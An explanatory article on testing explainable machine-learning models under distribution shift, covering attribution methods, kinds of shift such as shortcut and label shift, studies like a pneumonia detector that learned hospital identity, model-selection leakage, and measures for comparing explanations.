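# Testing explainable models under distribution shift: what consistent explanations do and do not show

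## What is tested: predictions, explanations and distribution shift

An explainable model is a machine-learning model that gives a prediction and an explanation of what the prediction is based on. The explanation may be a heat map over an image, a score for each word of a text, a list of intermediate concepts or a passage of written reasoning. Distribution shift is the difference between the data developers use to train and check such a model and the data other people later use it on. A test under distribution shift measures how often the model's predictions are right on the new data and whether its explanations remain similar to those it gave on the original data.

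One example is a tumour classifier that receives a patch, a small square of a scanned tissue slide, and returns a probability that the patch contains tumour. With each probability, the software displays a heat map showing in red the pixels that raised the score. The classifier is then installed at a hospital that contributed no training data, stains its tissue a little differently and uses another make of scanner. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) includes this task under the name Camelyon17, with lymph-node slides from five hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and 85,054 test patches from ten slides at a different hospital. A patch counts as tumour if a pathologist marked any pixel in its central region as tumour.

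A hospital that has just installed the software has no labels of its own, and getting them takes a pathologist's time. The heat maps come with every prediction and require almost no extra work, which is much of the reason to try to learn something from them.

### Distributions

A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. X is the input, here the patch, and Y is the true label, tumour or normal. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, which includes how common pale or crowded patches are. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the chance that a patch with a certain appearance contains tumour. A darker stain changes P(X). If patches that look the same contain tumour more often at one hospital than at another, P(Y|X) differs between the two.

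In-distribution data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital. Suppose one training hospital used a dark stain and also supplied most of the tumour patches. Dark tint would then predict tumour in the training data but not at the next hospital, which would make it a shortcut.

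A change in P(X) alone may look harmless, since the rule that links appearance to disease still holds. But a trained model only approximates that rule, and the approximation is usually best where training data were plentiful. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, followed a detector of fraudulent card payments through four successive periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 input features changed their distribution, while two statistical tests found no change in P(Y|X). The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine, still fell from 0.27 to 0.20. (The proportion of fraud moved too, so P(X) need not account for the whole fall.)

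### How attributions are made

The heat map in the pathologist's software is an attribution, which scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel, word or table column, contributed to one prediction. Four attribution methods come up often.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients. The method moves in a straight line from an empty baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, and computes the gradient along the way. The gradient is how fast the model's output changes as each pixel changes. A pixel's attribution is its average gradient along the path times the total change in that pixel. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. The gradient at the end point alone can mislead. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays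 flat, the gradient at 2 is zero, so an attribution based on that gradient would be zero even though the feature caused the whole rise.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids that mark where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the grids from the last such layer, weight each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add them together and set negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse. In two of the networks they used, it has 14 by 14 cells, which are stretched over the whole image. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, may miss small structures in tissue because its maps are coarse.

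*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts with the model's average prediction, before any feature value is known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. Computing the exact average takes too long when there are many features, so practical versions approximate it, often by treating the features as independent of one another.

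LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a model's prediction without needing its gradients. It makes many altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

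These methods can disagree about one prediction without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, which have values of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, whereas SHAP, which averages over the orders in which features can be added, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

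For a linear model the dispute goes away. Let the output be f(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_M x_M + b, and let μ_j be the mean of feature j over some reference data. The attribution of feature j is

w_j × (x_j − μ_j),

its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Lundberg and Lee derive this for SHAP with independent features. Integrated Gradients gives the same result with the feature means as baseline, because the gradient of a linear model is w_j at every point of the path. The attributions add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. (Lundberg and Lee print b as the starting value, which is correct only when the terms w_j μ_j sum to zero.)

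Suppose that a tumour score has a weight of 2 on the density of nuclei and 1 on the darkness of the stain, with training means of 0.5 and 0.4. Each feature's attribution is its weight times its difference from the mean. A patch with density 0.9 and darkness 0.4 therefore gets attributions of 0.8 for density and 0 for darkness, because its darkness equals the training mean. Another patch has darkness 0.7 and comes from a hospital where 0.7 is the average. Its darkness attribution is 0.3 against the training mean but 0 against the new hospital's mean. Anyone comparing attributions across hospitals therefore has to choose the reference mean first.

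All four methods give post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate procedure run on a finished model and don't affect its predictions. A self-explaining model produces its explanation as part of its output or as a step towards it. One kind first estimates concepts such as "crowded nuclei" and then computes the diagnosis from those estimates. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering is also self-explaining, at least in form.

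When a post-hoc heat map looks wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test to distinguish the two. A self-explaining model avoids this problem only if its output depends on its explanation, which is not guaranteed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) note in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that concept-based models, and text models that select words as their reasons, may still use unintended evidence even when their visible explanations are constrained.

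### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

| Quantity | What it measures | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive correctness | Whether predictions match the true labels | True labels for the new data |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the share of correct predictions | True labels and the model's confidence scores |
| Explanation consistency | How similar explanations remain across a stated comparison | The explanations and a measure of similarity |
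| Fidelity | How accurately an explanation describes what the output depends on | Access to the model, at least to run it on altered inputs |
| Plausibility | How well an explanation agrees with what a human expert would point to | Human annotations or judgements |

The simplest measure of correctness is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. It depends on a cut-off, the score above which the software labels a patch as tumour. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch scores higher than a randomly chosen normal patch, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Correct predictions can have implausible explanations. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested animal classifiers on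 photographs from a camera site outside the training data and found correct predictions whose heat maps partly highlighted tree branches.

Halving every score leaves AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the ranking, but it worsens calibration because the probabilities are now far too low. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct. It then averages these gaps, weighted by group size. A classifier that is right on 95 patches in 100 but gives a confidence of 60% every time has an ECE of 0.35. A classifier that gives 50% to every patch, in a set that is half tumour, has an ECE of zero even though it can't distinguish tumour patches from the others.

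Explanation consistency, which many papers call stability, requires no labels. It is also easy to achieve, since a procedure that spread credit evenly over every pixel of every image would be perfectly consistent. In the fraud study, the importance rankings for the unchanged detector correlated at 0.81 to 0.83 from one period to the next, while fidelity fell by 9.1% over the four periods. This modest fall comes from one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method. Li and colleagues trained one image classifier with a penalty on large attributions. Its maps were much more consistent than those from ordinary training, with an inconsistency score of 0.364 against 1.000, but its OOD accuracy was lower, at 71.2% against 74.6%. The reported spreads in accuracy are 2.1 and 1.3 points, so the accuracy loss is less certain than the gain in consistency.

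To measure fidelity, or faithfulness, a tester changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the model's output changes. Ozechi, for instance, replaced the top five features with their medians from the training period. High fidelity does not mean that the model is good. Dembinsky and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of clothing with a coloured square in one corner, and in the strongest setting the square matched the class in 95% of the training images. The ordinary model learned to depend on the square. Heat maps that highlighted the square could therefore score high on fidelity, even though any human judge would have called them implausible.

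In the opposite case, an explanation convinces people but misdescribes the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, which supplies a reason for each of a model's decisions. Its reasons may read very well but have nothing to do with the decisions. People can make the same mistake with heat maps. In *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026), an Integrated Gradients map of breast tissue agrees with the authors' expectation that dark, densely packed nuclei are a strong feature for predicting cancer, as they are for clinicians. This agreement shows that the explanation is plausible for one image. Testing its fidelity would require altering the nuclei in the image and checking whether the model's output changes.

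### Why explanations came to count as evidence about new data

A tumour classifier might rely on the nuclei or on the tint of the stain. Unlike tint, crowded nuclei are a sign of cancer at any hospital, so a model that relies on them should stay right when the tint changes. An explanation offers a way to find out which feature the model relies on before that change happens. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez trained models with a penalty for depending on features that experts had marked as irrelevant, and reported much better results when test conditions differed from training.

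Accuracy on held-out data from the same source cannot show whether a model will work on data from a different source. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects. LIME had shown why: the classifier gave weight to header words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always on the atheist side. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, did worse on held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the wrong classifier, but crowd workers with no training in machine learning usually picked the right one after seeing explanations for a handful of messages.

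The same researchers trained a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood on snow. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, and three did after seeing the explanations. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find that a classifier of doctors and nurses depended on faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%.

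In each of these experiments with people and heat maps, the explanation revealed a bad reason, and someone who knew the subject recognised it as bad. A computer can check whether heat maps are consistent across hospitals without anyone knowing what a tumour looks like. This makes the check easy to run, but it also means that nobody judges the reasons. If the heat maps at the new hospital resemble those at the old one, how much more likely are the new hospital's diagnoses to be correct?

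## Choosing the shift and checking that it is the intended one

A tester can learn different things from consistent heat maps depending on how the new hospital differs from the old ones. A darker stain, a lower rate of cancer and a different rule for what counts as tumour are all distribution shifts, but they affect predictions and explanations differently. The first step in any test is therefore to decide what should change between the training and test data and what should stay fixed.

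### Four kinds of shift

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | The chance of each label, given the input | The new hospital uses a darker stain |
| Label shift | How common each label is | What the inputs of each class look like | Tumour patches fall from one in two to one in ten |
| Change in P(Y\|X) alone | The chance of each label, given the input | How common each kind of input is | New pathologists stop counting isolated tumour cells as tumour |
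| Shortcut shift | How often the shortcut occurs with each label | The other features of each class | Dark stain no longer goes with tumour |

If a model is not retrained, its attributions depend only on the model, the input and any reference data the method uses, apart from random sampling in methods such as LIME. A shift can therefore alter the explanations only by changing the inputs or the reference data. A change in P(Y|X) alone changes neither. If pathologists see the same patches as before but label some of them differently, the model produces the same predictions and heat maps. Some of those predictions are now wrong, but no measure of explanation consistency can detect this.

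Under covariate shift, accuracy and explanations can change independently. The attribution for darkness can differ in darker patches even when the model classifies all of them correctly. Accuracy falls only if the model makes more errors on the darker patches.

Label shift mostly damages calibration. Suppose a patch's appearance is four times as common among tumour patches as among normal ones. If half of all patches contain tumour, the probability that this patch contains tumour is 0.8. If only one in ten does, the probability is about 0.31, but the model still outputs 0.8. (P(Y|X) has changed too, so the rows of the table overlap.) AUC should stay the same because the distribution of scores within each class has not changed. The average heat map will change simply because fewer patches contain tumour, but the average over tumour patches alone should not.

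Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, deliberately created a shortcut shift. They laid a translucent watermark over 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. On new pictures with the same 80/20 pattern, the networks had an AUC of 0.92. It fell to 0.79 when half the pictures of each animal carried the watermark, and to 0.86 when none did. The smaller loss without watermarks makes sense because a missing watermark pushes every picture towards "cat", which disturbs the ranking less.

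The explanations did not track this reliance well. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area extra importance even in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in that importance, while the watermark's usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. A conspicuous change in the inputs can therefore change the heat maps whether or not the model depends on it.

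### Natural domains, time periods and planted shortcuts

The simplest source of shifted data is a domain that already exists, such as another hospital or another camera site. *WILDS* collects ten datasets with such shifts. On its Camelyon17 dataset, networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. Real users meet shifts like this, but nobody controls what they consist of. Earlier research suggests that staining is the main difference between the Camelyon17 hospitals, though their patients and equipment may differ too. *WILDS* rules out label shift by making half the patches from every hospital tumour patches.

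Two choices in WILDS make the accuracy drop larger than a typical one. WILDS uses the hospital whose patches looked the most distinct as the test hospital, and it includes a dataset only if the shift reduced accuracy substantially. It excludes several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews because they caused only modest drops. WILDS is therefore useful for studying harmful shifts, but it can't show how often shifts do harm.

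A tester can also divide the data by time. In one WILDS dataset, models classify land use in satellite images, with images from before 2013 for training and images from 2016 onwards for testing. This split mimics what happens when a model stays in use, and it keeps information about the future out of training. However, the tester has only one sequence of events to work with and can't rerun 2016 with the same buildings and a different satellite. Successive periods are also not independent samples. Shifts can compound, too. In the satellite data, differences in accuracy between world regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years.

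A tester who plants a shortcut, such as Clark and colleagues' watermark or the coloured squares that Dembinsky and colleagues added to pictures of clothing, can set how strongly it correlates with the label and compare the same picture with and without it. The tester also knows which feature should not matter, unlike with data from a real hospital. But planted shortcuts are less realistic. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues warn in *WILDS* that models which withstand artificial shifts may not withstand natural ones, and they cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images.

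I would not choose one source for everything.

A planted shortcut is useful for testing whether explanations reveal what a model relies on, but a natural domain is better for testing whether the model will work at a new hospital.

### Keeping the new domain out of training

The test domain has to stay out of training. If a tester splits patches at random, patches from one slide end up in both the training set and the test set, and the test no longer shows how the model performs at a new hospital. If several domains are available, the tester can use each in turn as the test domain, to avoid basing conclusions on one unusual site. Li and colleagues did this with the four camera sites of Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs. Plain training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, reached an average accuracy of 46.1% at the site left out.

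Preprocessing counts as training too, since it can carry information from the test data into the model. Ozechi, for instance, used the earliest 60% of the card payments to choose the columns and the values for filling gaps, then applied both unchanged to the rest.

The easiest leak to overlook is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer picks by comparing trained models on a validation set. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test suite called DomainBed and compared three ways to make this choice. The first uses a validation set drawn from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and validates on it. The third validates on data from the test domain itself, which the paper calls an oracle method and does not consider valid for benchmarking.

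The choice of shift matters a great deal on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which how strongly colour correlates with the label varies by domain. The table shows test accuracy for plain training and for Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), a method for finding features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

| Source of validation data | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
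| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM gains almost twelve points when it is tuned on the test domain, but the gain disappears when it is tuned on validation data from the training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, covering nine training methods and seven image collections. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, however they chose the hyperparameters. Their plain training also beat the best published results on all four collections they compared, with 77.4% against 75.9% on one of them. They suspect this came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), careful tuning and, in one case, more training data, so model selection explains only part of the improvement. Although the ranking is limited to the methods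 of 2020, the warning about tuning applies to any later method that claims a gain on a new domain.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that models with high accuracy on validation data from the training domains often do poorly on the test domain. It suggests that this happens because the shortcut is also present in the validation data and can mislead model selection. One remedy is to validate on a separate domain. The WILDS developers did so with an extra hospital and found the results as good or better. In DomainBed, validating on each training domain in turn lowered the average accuracy of plain training from 67.0% to 63.8%, but about four fifths of that drop comes from Colored MNIST alone.

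Results also vary with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten seeds. The average of three runs would have a standard error of 3.7 points, enough to hide most differences between methods. With ten runs, the standard error would be 2.0 points. *WILDS* specifies ten seeds for this dataset and three for the others.

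A model may score low in a new domain because the data there is harder, not because of the shift. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to count where they grow close together, even for a model trained on those fields. To separate the two causes, a tester can add some of the target data to the training set and test on the rest. When the WILDS developers moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into training, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which points to the shift as the cause of the low score. They also studied New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations, but training on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not help, so the shift was not the cause.

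All these comparisons need true labels from the new domain, and enough of them in the rarer class. A few thousand images may contain only a few dozen cases of disease.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They held out 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University as an external test. The model trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

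The pooled AUC of 0.931 was misleading. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The pooled figure could exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. AUC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, so ranking Mount Sinai's X-rays above NIH's puts about 73% of pairs in the right order. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and random ordering gets half of those right. Ranking by hospital alone should therefore give an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

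A network could easily learn that rule. One trained to name the hospital was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but did not need them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The lung regions may therefore identify the hospital too, so a pneumonia heat map centred on the lungs would not rule out that the model was using the hospital as a clue.

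To test whether unequal disease rates cause the problem, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall. Widening the gap in rates between the two institutions, which strengthened the shortcut, raised AUC on new data from them but lowered it on data from Indiana. With equal rates, AUC was 0.739 on data from the two institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 and 0.641, respectively.

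The natural comparison is harder to interpret than this experiment. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the pooled model's AUC of 0.815 there has a wide 95% confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885). Mount Sinai also used a looser labeling rule than the other two institutions, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Despite its shortcut, the pooled model still had a higher AUC in Indiana than either model trained at a single institution (0.725 and 0.756), although the intervals overlap.

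Using data from one hospital may not prevent this problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments, at 41.1% and 32.8%.

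### Checking what changed

Testers can find some of these differences before testing the model. The usual first check compares one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of patches at the old hospital and 45% at the new one have a darkness below 0.5, the gap at that point is 0.25. With 50,000 cases on each side, a gap of less than one percentage point is statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative than the p-value. Testing many features also produces false alarms, about 20 for every 400 unshifted features at the usual 5% level, unless the tester corrects for multiple tests.

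Checking features separately misses changes in how they combine. In both the 80/20 and 50/50 versions of Clark and colleagues' images, half carry a watermark. A test on the watermark alone would find no difference, although the shift between the versions lowered the networks' AUC by 13 points.

A domain classifier can detect such combinations. The tester mixes inputs from both domains, trains a classifier to predict which domain each came from, and measures its accuracy on inputs held back from training. With equal numbers from each domain, accuracy clearly above 50% means the inputs differ. The network that identified the hospital in the pneumonia study is an example. Such a classifier also helps check that only the intended property has changed. If a tester has standardised the stain at two hospitals and the classifier can still tell them apart, some other difference remains.

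High accuracy here does not mean that the shift is harmful. Zech and colleagues' network also recognised 95.6% of the Indiana X-rays, yet the two pneumonia models trained at a single institution showed no significant loss there. (With 39 cases, only a large loss would have been significant.)

Neither check concerns P(Y|X). For that, the tester trains the domain classifier twice, once on the inputs alone and once on the inputs together with the true labels. Let D be the domain. If P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, then

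P(D | X, Y) = P(D | X),

which means that someone who already knows the input learns nothing about the domain from the label. If the labels do improve the classifier by more than shuffled labels would, P(Y|X) has probably changed.

The reverse inference, from a null result to a stable P(Y|X), is much weaker. Suppose that 4% of payments in the new period are fraudulent, and that a quarter of those frauds look exactly like payments that used to be genuine. A detector trained on the old data will miss that quarter, which is only 1% of all payments. Giving the domain classifier the label raises its accuracy on these payments from 50% to 100%, but this adds only half a percentage point to its overall accuracy, which noise can easily hide. Ozechi takes a null result in data with 3% to 4% fraud as evidence that P(Y|X) was stable, but the result is compatible with a change of this kind.

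The test can also fail because the inputs differ too much. If a network can identify the hospital from the X-ray 99.9% of the time, adding the label can barely improve its accuracy, however much the labelling rules differ. The test could therefore miss Mount Sinai's looser definition of pneumonia. More fundamentally, if no patch at the old hospital resembled a certain patch at the new one, the data contain nothing to compare its label with.

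A report of a null result is more useful if it includes the smallest change the test could have detected. A tester can estimate this by altering the labels of a known share of the new cases, then repeating the test with larger shares until it detects the change.

### Models pretrained on very broad data

All these checks require a sample of the training data, but many models are pretrained on a large general collection and then fine-tuned on a smaller set for the task. Zech and colleagues' networks, for example, began with weights trained on ImageNet, a large database of photographs. WILDS keeps two leaderboards for Camelyon17, one for networks trained from scratch without special treatment of colour and one that allows pretraining and colour techniques. Without this separation, nobody could tell whether a better score at the test hospital came from the training method or the additional data.

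It may be impossible to say whether a domain is new to a model pretrained on much of the public internet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons. Pretraining data from the internet almost certainly includes cartoons, and it may include the test images themselves if they come from a public benchmark.

Images made after pretraining ended cannot have been in the pretraining data, but they can still closely resemble images that were, as a new photograph of a dog resembles older ones. It is safer to claim only that the test hospital contributed nothing to the fine-tuning data. Testers can claim slightly more if they plant a shortcut themselves. If they add a watermark during fine-tuning and then change which class it goes with, they know how that association shifted, whatever the model saw in pretraining.

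## Measuring whether explanations stay the same

After choosing and checking a shift, a tester runs the model on both sets of data and compares the explanations. Researchers use the word "consistent" for at least three different comparisons, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three comparisons

In a two-model comparison, the tester gives the same input to two versions of a model. If developers retrain the tumour classifier with slides from the new hospital, they can run one patch through the old and new versions and compare the heat maps. Because the patch is the same, any difference comes from the models or from randomness in the attribution method. The comparison shows whether retraining changed what the model relies on. It doesn't involve a distribution shift unless the tester repeats it in each domain.

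A paired comparison gives one model the same content in two styles, such as one tissue slide scanned on two scanners. The tumour cells are in the same place in both scans, so a model that relies on them should produce similar heat maps. If the heat map moves, the scanner is the cause. Pairs are therefore very informative about a shift, but they are scarce because hospitals seldom scan each other's slides. Testers can create pairs by recolouring images, though the result then applies only to that recolouring. The two images also have to line up, because moving a scan by a few pixels moves the heat map too.

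A population comparison runs one model on two unrelated sets of inputs, such as last year's patches from the old hospital and this year's from the new one. The tester compares the average importance of each feature, or the whole distribution of its attributions. This is usually the only comparison a newly equipped hospital can make. Ozechi's comparison of importance rankings between periods is an example.

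Average attributions can hide large changes. Suppose the classifier relies on nuclei in tumour patches and on stain in normal patches at the old hospital, and does the reverse at the new one. If half the patches at each hospital contain tumour, the averages could be identical. Comparing tumour patches only with tumour patches would reveal the change, but it requires labels. Grouping patches by predicted class doesn't require labels, but each group then includes patches the model misclassified.

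All three comparisons differ from tests of robustness to small perturbations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues) tested ten attribution methods on medical images after JPEG compression, speckle noise or a loss of contrast. It also searched for tiny changes to an image that reduce the importance of its highest-ranked pixels without changing the predicted class. Explanations were often unstable, even when the changes to the image were too small to see. But a heat map that is stable under JPEG compression may still change with a new stain, and one that a deliberate attack can alter may be stable on images from another hospital.

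"Stability" and "consistency" also have other meanings. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call an explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected. In their example, a network classifies a photograph as a loggerhead turtle when given only the parts chosen by LIME, but adding three more parts changes the prediction to coral reef. Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, measures whether the features that most affect a prediction also most affect its explanation. A high score on either measure does not mean that explanations are similar in two domains.

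### Measures of similarity

Suppose a tumour classifier uses five features and a tester runs it on two scans of the same slide. The attributions are (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04) for one scan and (0.30, 0.50, 0.10, 0.04, 0.06) for the other. The two most important features have swapped places, and so have the two least important.

| Measure | Value | Value for identical explanations |
|---|---|---|
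| Cosine similarity | 0.886 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.0 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.110 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.22 | 0 |

Cosine similarity multiplies the two attributions of each feature, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²).

Here the cosine similarity is 0.3148 / 0.3552. Doubling every attribution in one explanation doesn't change the score. The largest attributions affect it most, and it tends to be high when no attributions are negative. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

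Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If d_i is the difference between feature i's two ranks and there are n features without ties, it equals

1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

Four of the five features move by one rank each, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. Swapping the two lowest-ranked features lowers the correlation as much as swapping the two highest-ranked. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, most of the 50,176 ranks may belong to background pixels that people ignore.

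Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. For heat maps, testers often use intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in at least one. The two scores are not interchangeable, since two sets of equal size that share half their members have an overlap of 0.5 but an IoU of 0.33.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window. With means μ, standard deviations σ, covariance σ_ab and small constants c_1 and c_2 that prevent division by zero, the score for a window is

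(2μ_a μ_b + c_1)(2σ_ab + c_2) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c_1)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c_2)).

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is 1 when the windows match in brightness, contrast and pattern. It needs features with positions, so it does not apply to the five features in the example.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats each explanation as a set of probabilities that sum to 1. It equals Σ a_i ln(a_i / b_i). Its value usually changes if a and b trade places, and it is infinite if a feature has some weight in a but none in b. A tester has to convert or remove negative attributions before using KL divergence.

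Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. In the example, 0.20 moves from the first feature to the second and 0.02 from the fourth to the fifth. If each move covers a distance of one, the total is 0.22. When a small highlighted spot moves to the neighbouring cell of a heat map, the IoU may fall to zero while the earth mover's distance stays small. KL divergence and earth mover's distance can also compare two populations, for instance using the distribution of one feature's attributions at each hospital.

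The right measure depends on how people use the explanation. In the example, the explanation has changed completely for a doctor who reads only the top feature, but not at all for one who reads the top two as a set. Repetto and colleagues found that, under natural noise, some attribution methods kept individual pixel values similar while others kept the important regions in place. The choice of measure therefore affects which method looks best. Tools such as the Explanation Stability Index and the Explanation Shift Detector reduce a change in explanations to one number, so it is important to know what that number measures.

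### The noise floor

An IoU of 0.6 between two heat maps is hard to interpret without knowing how much they would differ if nothing of interest had changed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that refuses someone a loan. SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same network and applicant ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. SHAP hides features by replacing them with values from other cases, and each run used a different random sample of those cases.

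To compare the sources of this noise, Hwang and colleagues varied the explainer's random seed with the model fixed, then the model's seed with the explainer fixed. The explainer caused more disagreement on two datasets with about 45,000 cases each, while retraining the model generally caused more on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases. Disagreement persisted even when the model was very confident. When the top feature had changed, the two sets of attributions were often still close in straight-line distance.

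In the same experiments, replacing the random sample with a few cluster centres that summarise the data made SHAP more repeatable. But the resulting attributions could differ sharply from those computed with the full training set, so a low noise floor does not make the explanations accurate.

Repeated runs take a lot of computing time. One run on 9,000 loan cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. But a tester may not need many runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) estimated the stability of LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which explains a prediction by showing altered examples that would change it. Using five runs mildly distorted the estimates on one dataset, and only a deliberately random explainer needed more than five.

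Retraining can leave a clear mark on explanations. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks of the same design several times, changing only the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks a set of attributions came from. If M is its accuracy, their consistency score is

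1 − the average of 2 × |M − 0.5|,

so 1 means that the classifier cannot tell the networks apart and 0 means that it always can. Networks that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays scored 0.33 with SHAP. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network scored 0.07, while a support vector machine, an older kind of model whose training problem has a single best solution, scored 0.94.

These scores show that the networks differ, but not by how much. If one network always gave slightly more weight to a single corner pixel, a classifier could separate the two networks perfectly and the score would be 0. A doctor looking at the heat maps might still see no difference.

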